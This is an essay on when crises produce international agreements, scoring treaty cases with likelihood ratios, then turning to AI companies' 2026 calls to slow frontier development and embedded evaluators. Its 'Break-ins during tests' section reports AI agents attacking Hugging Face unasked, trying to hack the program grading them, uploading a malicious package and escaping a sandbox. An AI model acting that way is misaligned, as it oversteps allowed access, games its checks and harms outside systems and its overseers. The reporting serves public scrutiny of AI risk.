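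| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognized problem** | Yes, but mainly an American one | Yes | Yes |
| **Ready solution** | Yes for American rules; model agreements on emergency help | Yes, guidelines on notification and help, and safety codes | Yes, existing review visits |
| **Favourable politics** | In the United States | For notification and help, not for outside control of reactors | For voluntary measures only |
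| **Result** | Stricter American rules, no treaty | Two binding treaties without limits on reactors | Non-binding action plan |

### Five conditions for a warning shot

People who work on AI policy often call an event a "warning shot" if it makes a larger future danger seem real. Researchers have compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone depletion and Covid-19 to find out when such events lead to international agreements. They propose five conditions:

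1. An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political interests are aligned.
5. A technical or policy solution is available.

Chernobyl fits the list well, at least for accident notification. Both superpowers already belonged to the IAEA, and investigators could trace the fallout to one reactor. Ozone fits less well than it now seems to. An observer in 1986 would have doubted that the second and fifth conditions were met, because the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was unconfirmed and CFC coolants had no ready replacement.

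The fourth condition is the most vulnerable to hindsight. Fischer says that in August 1986 Soviet officials were frank with Western experts about most of their reactor's faults, which few people would have predicted early that year. Institutions and draft solutions are easier to check in advance, but nobody can know before an accident whether its cause will be clear or its harm will cross a border.

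The researchers chose well-documented cases that often come up in debates about AI, which favours events with large consequences. Fischer describes several lesser-known Soviet warnings. An accident near Kyshtym in the 1950s contaminated a large region. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 exposed major weaknesses in the reactor type. In 1983 operators in Lithuania discovered the faulty control-rod design that probably contributed to the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. Soviet authorities knew of the defects and did little about them, while the public and foreign governments knew almost nothing. Publicity therefore seems to be another condition for action, one that is easy to overlook when studying only famous cases.

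Publicity does not guarantee prompt action either. Castle Bravo's fallout crossed borders and had an obvious source, yet governments took nine years to ban atmospheric tests. Treaties can also come without a famous disaster. The 1979 convention on nuclear material grew out of recommendations the IAEA issued in 1972.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, includes three more crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, which hit all the major economies, regulators agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks, known as Basel III. The case seems to meet all five conditions, but the Basel standards have no legal force until countries adopt them.

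In May 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Hackers had exploited a known flaw, so the technical fix was simple. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of an institution with authority over the problem. The case supports the first condition.

Covid-19 fits this pattern less well. Its origin remained in dispute and governments competed for vaccines, so the second and fourth conditions were not met. Members of the World Health Organization still adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The treaty has no strong means of enforcement, and the United States did not take part. The missing conditions may have weakened and delayed the agreement without preventing it.

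Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the original comparison has only four cases. The list is a reasonable guide to what governments could prepare but a weak basis for predicting what they will do after a disaster.

### Whether to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. The United States and China put national advantage first, and smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology. A financial collapse caused by AI, or a loss of control over a system, might make inaction worse for governments than cooperation and weaken the usual vetoes. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they recommend preparing for one by drafting treaties, giving public AI safety institutes emergency powers and building ways to shut systems down. They call this approach "second-best".

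Some people think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is undeniable and it harms all the major powers equally. Nobody can arrange those conditions, and an accident that hurt one country more than its rival might intensify the competition between them. They also accept that past crises have not reliably produced good governance.

Chernobyl led to two treaties, but also to several poor decisions. European governments set different limits on radioactivity in food, so strawberries considered safe in one country could be illegal to sell in another. International bodies took years to agree on common standards. Italy gave up its four nuclear plants, none of which shared Chernobyl's design, while Russia and Ukraine continued their programmes at a slower pace.

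Early explanations of a disaster can also lead regulators to focus on the wrong problem. In 1986 investigators put most of the blame for Chernobyl on its operators. By 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers gave much more weight to the reactor's design. A detailed safety treaty written in the summer of 1986 might have concentrated on staff discipline.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima, although none faced a comparable tsunami. The decision revived an earlier policy, since Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had only recently extended its reactors' lives. After a disaster, a government can quickly adopt a solution it already has, even if that solution addresses a different danger. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that deaths from air pollution made up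 most of the phase-out's cost.

These cases support drafting rules before a crisis more than waiting for one. Early drafting gives experts time to find mistakes, and governments can adopt some of the rules without a disaster. But a draft does not make governments willing to accept expensive limits. Although the IAEA had texts on both accident reporting and reactor safety, governments quickly made only the reporting rules binding after Chernobyl. An AI crisis could similarly produce a duty to report dangerous incidents while leaving companies free to build the systems that cause them.

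## Which early signs separated the cases, and how much five cases can prove

Officials who draft a rule before a crisis cannot know whether governments will ever adopt it. A leading indicator would help them by showing, before the outcome is known, which outcome is more likely. The histories of ozone, climate, nuclear testing, recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research suggest eight candidates. Only one was present in all three cases that led to lasting limits and absent from the two that stalled, and it appeared late in two of those three cases.

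### Eight signs and how to score them

Each sign needs a test that someone could apply on a given date with the information then available, because two people who score the same case separately should get the same answers. "Producer" in the table means anyone who carries out the risky activity, including weapons laboratories and biologists.

| Sign | Score "yes" if, on the scoring date: |
|---|---|
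| Named limit with a date | A formal proposal states which activity must stop or shrink, by how much and by when |
| Leader already bound | The country that does most of the activity limits at least part of it at home, with a penalty |
| Producers' interest | At least one of the largest producers has a workable substitute or publicly supports common rules |
| Gain from acting alone | The country whose participation matters most would gain from the limit even if no other country adopted it |
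| Detection | Outsiders could discover a serious breach with existing methods |
| Control of access | Some body can already withhold money, licences or a market from most producers |
| Price for outsiders | The proposal makes those who stay out lose trade, money or access |
| Scheduled revision | The limit has a fixed date or interval for reconsidering it |

Scheduled revision is different from a right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. None of the treaties set conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most of their exit rules covered withdrawal by a single country.

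A case counts as ending in action if a binding rule took effect within ten years of the scoring date, covered most of the activity people had first worried about, and lasted as long as experts still took the danger seriously. Ozone and recombinant DNA meet this test. Nuclear testing also meets it, because the first alarm was about fallout, which the 1963 treaty greatly reduced.

Climate counts as stalled because ten years after 1991 the Kyoto Protocol was not in force and the United States, then the largest emitter, had rejected it. Gain-of-function research counts as stalled because the American government lifted its funding pause in 2017 and replaced it with a review that rarely applied. Both cases produced some binding rules, and "stalled" means only that those rules covered little or did not last.

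### The scores

A question mark means that the evidence from the time does not settle the answer.

| Sign | Ozone, end of 1984 | Ozone, end of 1986 | Climate, end of 1991 | Testing, end of 1958 | Testing, end of 1962 | Recombinant DNA, January 1975 | Gain-of-function, January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named limit with a date | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader already bound | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
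| Producers' interest | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain from acting alone | ? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | ? |
| Detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of access | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Price for outsiders | No | ? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scheduled revision | No | ? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Outcome** | Acted | Acted | Stalled | Acted | Acted | Acted | Stalled |

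The testing scores for 1958 refer to a ban on all tests, and those for 1962 refer to a ban that exempted underground tests. Scoring 1962 this way uses some hindsight, because governments were still arguing about inspections for a full ban at the end of that year. Weapons laboratories could replace atmospheric tests with underground ones, but they had no substitute for testing altogether.

The ozone case also looks clearer now than it did in 1986. Sunstein argues that the United States stood to gain by acting alone, but officials put dollar figures on that gain only later. The treaty of September 1987 included trade penalties and a way to revise its limits, but at the end of 1986 negotiators had barely begun work on the text. Signs that depend on a treaty's wording may therefore appear too late to give much warning.

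Specific terms and detectable breaches would both have misled an observer in the climate and flu cases. In 1991 European governments wanted rich countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The flu researchers of 2012 said which experiments they would stop and for how many days. Breaches were detectable in both cases because governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel a country burns, and virologists usually publish their results.

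NIH was the main funder in both biology disputes, so control over money did not separate them. No comparable body existed for ozone or nuclear testing, yet both led to treaties. Only in the ozone case had the United States already passed a law restricting its own industry, so anyone who treated a domestic law as essential would have wrongly expected the talks on testing and Asilomar to achieve nothing.

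At the end of 1984, ozone had only two clear "yes" answers, the American spray-can ban and the ability to measure CFCs in the air. Climate also had two in 1991. An observer could not have told from these totals that ozone was three years from a treaty with deep cuts.

### What one perfect match is worth

Producers' interest is the only sign that fits all five cases, if ozone and testing are judged at their later dates. Large producers had a substitute or supported common rules in the three cases that led to action, but in neither of the two that stalled.

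The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears before one outcome than before the other. Here the sign appeared in 3 cases out of 3 against 0 out of 2, which makes the ratio infinite and the next case with the sign a certainty. Five cases cannot justify that. A standard correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary case with the sign and one without it to each group:

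Acted: (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 4/5

Stalled: (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 1/4

Likelihood ratio: 4/5 ÷ 1/4 = 3.2

Suppose an observer initially gives a new case a 20 per cent chance of leading to action, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If the sign is present, the odds rise to 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8, and the chance to 0.8 / 1.8, or 44 per cent. Even with the sign's perfect record, inaction remains slightly more likely than action. If the sign is missing, the same method lowers the chance of action to 6 per cent.

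The 20 per cent is an illustration, because nobody has counted how often elite agreement on a danger leads to rules. The size of the correction is also a choice. Some statisticians would add half a case instead of a whole one, which gives a ratio of 5.25 and a final chance of 57 per cent. This choice alone moves the answer by 13 points because the data contribute very little.

The other signs separate the cases less well. If question marks count as "no", the ratio is 2.4 for a country that gains by acting alone and 1.6 for a leader that has already bound its industry. For the remaining five signs it is between 0.8 and 1.1, so they hardly change the odds.

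Producers' interest, the best sign, is also weaker if the cases are scored earlier. If ozone is scored in 1984 and testing in 1958, recombinant DNA is the only one of the three cases that led to action with a "yes" on this sign. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.6, which raises a 20 per cent chance of action to only 29 per cent. DuPont endorsed a freeze about a year before the Montreal Protocol, when people close to the talks might have guessed the result anyway.

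Luck could also have produced the match. There are ten ways to pick three cases out of five, so a meaningless sign present in three of them has a 1 in 10 chance of matching exactly the three that led to action. With eight independent signs of this kind, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. The people who proposed such signs also knew how the cases had ended, so these eight were not a random selection.

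### Why the ratios cannot be multiplied

Several weak signs can be combined into a strong forecast only if each brings separate information. If they do, three signs with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 each give a combined ratio of about 33, which raises a 20 per cent chance to 89 per cent. In the ozone case, however, three of the signs largely reflected one event, the American ban of 1978. The ban bound the leading country's industry, gave DuPont a reason to want common rules and meant that the country had already paid for some of the cuts a treaty would require.

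The correct way to combine two signs is to multiply the first sign's ratio by the second sign's ratio among cases that already have the first. Neither stalled case had the producers' sign, so there are no failures from which to estimate how often a second sign appears alongside it. Five cases can support a rough figure for a single sign, but not for a combination.

### Different ways to code the same cases

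Reasonable people could classify some outcomes differently. Testing might count as stalled, because governments set out to ban all tests and then carried out more of them underground. Climate might count as a case of action, because Kyoto's limits became law for its members. The table shows how each choice affects the producers' sign.

| Coding | Sign present, acted | Sign present, stalled | Likelihood ratio | A 20% chance becomes |
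|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored above | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3.2 | 44% |
| Producers in 1962 judged against a full test ban | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2.4 | 38% |
| Testing stalled | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Climate acted | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Testing stalled and climate acted | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1.2 | 23% |

In the third row, the outcome is judged against a full ban, but the sign is still judged against a partial one. Someone who judged both against a full ban would score the sign as absent, and the ratio would rise to 3.75. The forecast therefore depends partly on which treaty the observer has in mind, which is often unclear during negotiations.

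The five cases are not a random sample. People remember them because the danger was dramatic or the result was large. Warnings that led to a quick, dull regulation or to nothing are easy to forget. If a search found five forgotten failures, and producers had supported common rules in two of them, the ratio would drop from 3.2 to 2.4.

The cases are not fully independent, because climate negotiators copied the ozone model of a framework convention followed by a protocol. Prominent experts issued warnings in all five cases, so the comparison cannot show whether such warnings make a rule more likely. Testing that would require cases where a similar danger existed but no group of prominent experts warned about it.

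### A test on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans governments from developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. At the end of 1971 it would have scored "yes" on five signs. The draft stated what had to stop, set a deadline for destroying stocks, and provided for a review conference after five years. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries. The United States had nuclear weapons as a substitute and little to lose from acting alone.

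The Biological Weapons Convention lacked a way to detect violations, control of access, and penalties for outsiders. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare it with four other security arrangements and note that it has no formal inspection process and relies on governments to consult one another and share information voluntarily.

The producers' sign would have correctly predicted a treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors, rather than the convention's own procedures, exposed the programme.

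This case can be counted as action or as a stall. If it is counted as action, the ratio for the producers' sign rises only from 3.2 to 3.3. If it is counted as a stall, because the largest programme carried on, the ratio falls to 2. A producer's interest may help to get a treaty signed, but it does not ensure that other producers obey it. The United States stopped its programme when it had nuclear weapons as a substitute, but the Soviet Union continued even though it had them too.

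The lack of a way to detect breaches did more harm here than the scores for the first five cases suggest, because a government cannot respond to a breach it does not know about. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that no outside authority can force countries to obey an arms control agreement, so they generally rely on reciprocity, each complying because the others do.

Later attempts to add inspections failed. The United States rejected one verification proposal, partly to protect companies' confidential information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) blames the long deadlock on three things: many governments and companies have a stake in the research, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of it serves medicine as well as weapons. These reasons fit recent decades better than 1972, when few countries had such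 programmes and the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors.

### A test on plastics

Negotiators have not finished the plastics treaty, so a prediction made about it now cannot be fitted to the outcome. Talks began in 2022 with a two-year timetable, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). They collapsed in Geneva in August 2025 but are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

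About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to address growth in production, and the European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production. According to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, the chair's new guide for negotiators includes optional wording that would leave production, or just production levels, outside the treaty. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said it "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". The chair replied that everyone has to be able to accept the result.

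If the proposed limit is a cap on production, the plastics case scores poorly. Governments have not agreed on a figure or a date. The industry warns that caps would raise costs, and no cheap substitute covers most uses. Breaches would probably be detectable, because large plants make most raw plastic and governments record trade in it. No world body controls access to the market.

The producers' sign is missing for plastics. If the plastics talks are close to an outcome, its absence would lower a 20 per cent chance of action to 6 per cent. If they instead resemble ozone in 1984 or nuclear testing in 1958, when the sign was also missing, the chance falls only to 17 per cent. The talks are four years old, and the scores don't show which comparison is right.

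A treaty on waste management is more likely, because the United States supports one. Some of its duties might be binding, but it would not limit the growth of production. Anyone who wants to check the prediction later should decide now whether such a treaty would count as success.

Kim and Bridgewater (2025), in *Environmental treaties are paralysed*, blame the collapse of the Geneva talks on the consensus requirement, which lets the least willing countries set the terms. They suggest voting, or agreements among smaller groups of countries. The European acid rain treaties took the second approach. For plastics, a smaller group would probably need trade restrictions, because producers could move to countries that stayed out. Kim and Bridgewater's statement that nobody was proposing further negotiations turned out to be premature.

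### What studies of many treaties add

Hundreds of treaties offer more data than five cases. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest synthesis of research on treaties' effects. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 quantitative studies.

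Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for their results to be combined. The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the researchers converted every result to a common statistical scale. They then compared treaties in six areas: trade and finance, security, the environment, maritime issues, human rights and humanitarian crises.

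Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. In the other five areas, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and some treaties were associated with harm. For example, child labour increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences.

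Among treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators in a large forum weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

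This supports penalties for breaking a treaty or staying out of it, which the five cases could hardly test. But governments choose which treaties to join, and they accept penalties most easily when they already intend to comply, so enforcement could appear to improve behaviour that would have been good anyway.

The same problem caused an earlier dispute over whether treaties change what countries do or mainly attract those already willing to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can do both, so evidence that willing countries join first does not show that joining has no effect. Researchers still have to separate a treaty's effect from countries' prior willingness, which is difficult because they cannot assign countries to treaties at random.

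The timing of the effects also makes it unclear whether the treaties caused them. The synthesis found the largest effects when researchers evaluated treaties at signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none once treaties came into force, the only stage at which penalties apply. Governments may prepare for the penalties, as many did when they cut CFCs before the Montreal Protocol took effect, or they may sign after they have already changed course.

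The word "enforcement" may also be too broad. The plan the team published beforehand, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. The later description is narrower but still covers punishments as different as a trade ban and expulsion from a committee.

Other research casts doubt on the success of trade treaties. *Big Treaties, Small Effects* examines 27 agreements that the United States made under a 1934 law. The agreements greatly increased imports of particular goods but did not raise total imports from the partner countries. Whether a treaty "worked" can therefore depend on which imports a researcher measures.

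Human rights specialists also disagree about the effects of human rights treaties. Some recent studies find that human rights improve after countries ratify them. Chilton and Posner (2018) reply in *Treaties and Human Rights* that those studies may have mistaken a long-term trend for an effect of the treaties. If Chilton and Posner are right, the low average in the synthesis is easier to believe, at least for human rights.

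Wasil and colleagues call verification essential, which seems to conflict with the finding that oversight and transparency did not help. Both can be true, because discovering a breach changes little unless someone acts on it, and penalties depend on breaches being found. The synthesis compared these features one at a time, so it is weak evidence about how they work together.

All of this research covers only existing treaties, so it can help governments decide what to put in a treaty but cannot show how often a warning leads to one. An average effect near zero is also consistent with individual successes, such as the Montreal Protocol.

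In *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, Kalfagianni and Young (2022) reviewed 147 articles and concluded that an agreement's success depends on credible leadership and attention to how countries carry it out, as well as penalties.

In 2015, Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen proposed three conditions for treaties with social aims: incentives that match the participants' interests, institutions that reward compliance or punish breaches, and well-funded groups that push for action. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* used these conditions to explain why a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad had changed little in four rich countries after four years.

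The eight signs cover the first two of these conditions but not the third, organized supporters. Such supporters mattered in the ozone case, where a few American officials held out for deep cuts. Their presence would be hard to use as a ninth sign, because an observer in 1986 could have counted those officials but not known how long they would hold out.

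## AI: who agrees on the risk and what companies have done voluntarily

CFC manufacturers spent more than a decade playing down the danger of their product. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, have warned since 2023 that their systems could cause a catastrophe, while competing to build more powerful ones. In September 2026, several of them also said the whole industry should slow down.

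### From one sentence to a call to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months. Elon Musk signed it and launched an AI company the same year. That May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose any specific measure. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

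By 2026 the companies had a more specific worry, that AI would soon do most of the research that produces better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It supported a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone.

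The following month 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a "real risk" that AI would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

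OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in early September and said that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed. OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were doing 3.1 days of work for each day a person worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

On 12 September the heads of the main companies all backed a slowdown within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published an essay in the morning arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. About an hour later Musk, whose company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed soon after noon. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work.

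| | Does a serious risk exist? | How large is it? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | Comparable to pandemics and nuclear war | No specific measure |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Yes | Hard to predict | The US government should support work on tools for slowing down |
| Company heads, 12 September 2026 | Yes | No shared estimate | Slow down, by an amount still to be agreed |

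Agreement is weakest on what to do about the risk. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman later went over three proposals the industry had discussed with employees, and that getting every developer to accept one of them would be hard. Competition law may also stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

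### What AI researchers think

A petition doesn't show what share of a field agrees with it. The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure agreement among AI researchers by surveying them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The 2024 results are still to come, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

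Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question beforehand. Part of the gap is probably because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

Researchers also disagree about recursive self-improvement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. The interviewees disagreed on when it might happen and how to govern it.

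Support for slowing down now extends well beyond the companies' leaders, to AI researchers and the American public. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) described five national polls that year in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

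Some prominent researchers reject the premise. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence, and has compared their intelligence to a cat's, To Vima reports. That comparison has become harder to defend as such systems have solved important problems in mathematics, though this does not show that they would escape human control. Other critics think the focus on extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Someone could accept this argument about priorities and still want frontier companies to slow down.

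### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, models from at least four companies entered real computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, without being asked to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hack the program grading them, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

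Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). Anthropic concluded that its models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems.

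The damage was small, but the incidents seem to have changed some positions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors.

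AI companies also faced pressure from the midterm elections, less than two months away, and from an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity. Berkowitz suggests that public restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Maxwell and colleagues' model of voluntary limits predicts that companies will do more to restrain themselves when they expect a law. The July statement did not mention any incident, so the break-ins probably strengthened an existing concern rather than creating it.

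They did not persuade President Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Commitments and proposals in Amodei's essays

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

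Amodei's September essay contained one commitment, to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, added several measures the company had taken or was taking. The table separates these measures from the steps that depend on other people.

| Measure | Who has to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Anthropic | Promised in September, begun in October |
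| Delay training of the next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Under way |
| Hold back general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Anthropic | Under way |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Adopted as an experiment |
| Move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security | Anthropic | Under way |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | AI companies in democracies, with government help | Proposed |
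| Pass a law on frontier AI | US Congress | Proposed |
| Seek international limits, including with China | Governments | Proposed |

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wants to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident caused the delay and that the company will extend it if January's progress is unsatisfactory. The staff now moving to safety work include several senior leaders of Anthropic's work on capabilities.

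Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research on later ones, longer than the 14 days Anthropic has chosen. A company that trained four frontier models a year would be barred from using its newest model in this research for 56 days of the year under the voluntary rule, and for 240 to 360 days under the proposed law. It could still use its older models.

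Everything Anthropic has done itself is voluntary, and it has dropped a voluntary commitment before. In its 2023 safety policy, the company promised to pause if its models became more capable than its precautions could handle, but in February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It later argued that a company stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Nine months after dropping the commitments, it delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. The company is now showing more restraint than it has promised, but it can reverse the delay on its own.

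### Objections from two directions

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, argues that slowing down would let China catch up. He also suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeals would look like a bid for favourable regulation or an "election-season psyop".

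Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead, which in November he put at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead, so American companies could repeat it only a few times unless Chinese companies slowed too. Sacks's dare was also a reasonable test, and Anthropic has at least partly met it.

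In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to letting companies decide. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already has. He wants public authorities to set the rules and hold companies responsible for the harm they cause.

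Amodei answers some of this in his second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he opposes using a federal law to block most stricter state laws and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only favourable rules would probably want the opposite on both points. But Karpf's main objection is about who decides, and it would still apply if all of Amodei's proposals were sensible.

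### What embedded evaluators can publish

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to lose their independence, especially if the people they check earn several times as much and might one day hire them. The chemical industry's experience supports his view, since outside audits of Responsible Care had no clear effect on emissions or accidents.

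In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

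METR has already published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

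But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the evidence for METR's published conclusion. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible and will come up again, because details of how a company speeds up its research are useful to both the public and its rivals.

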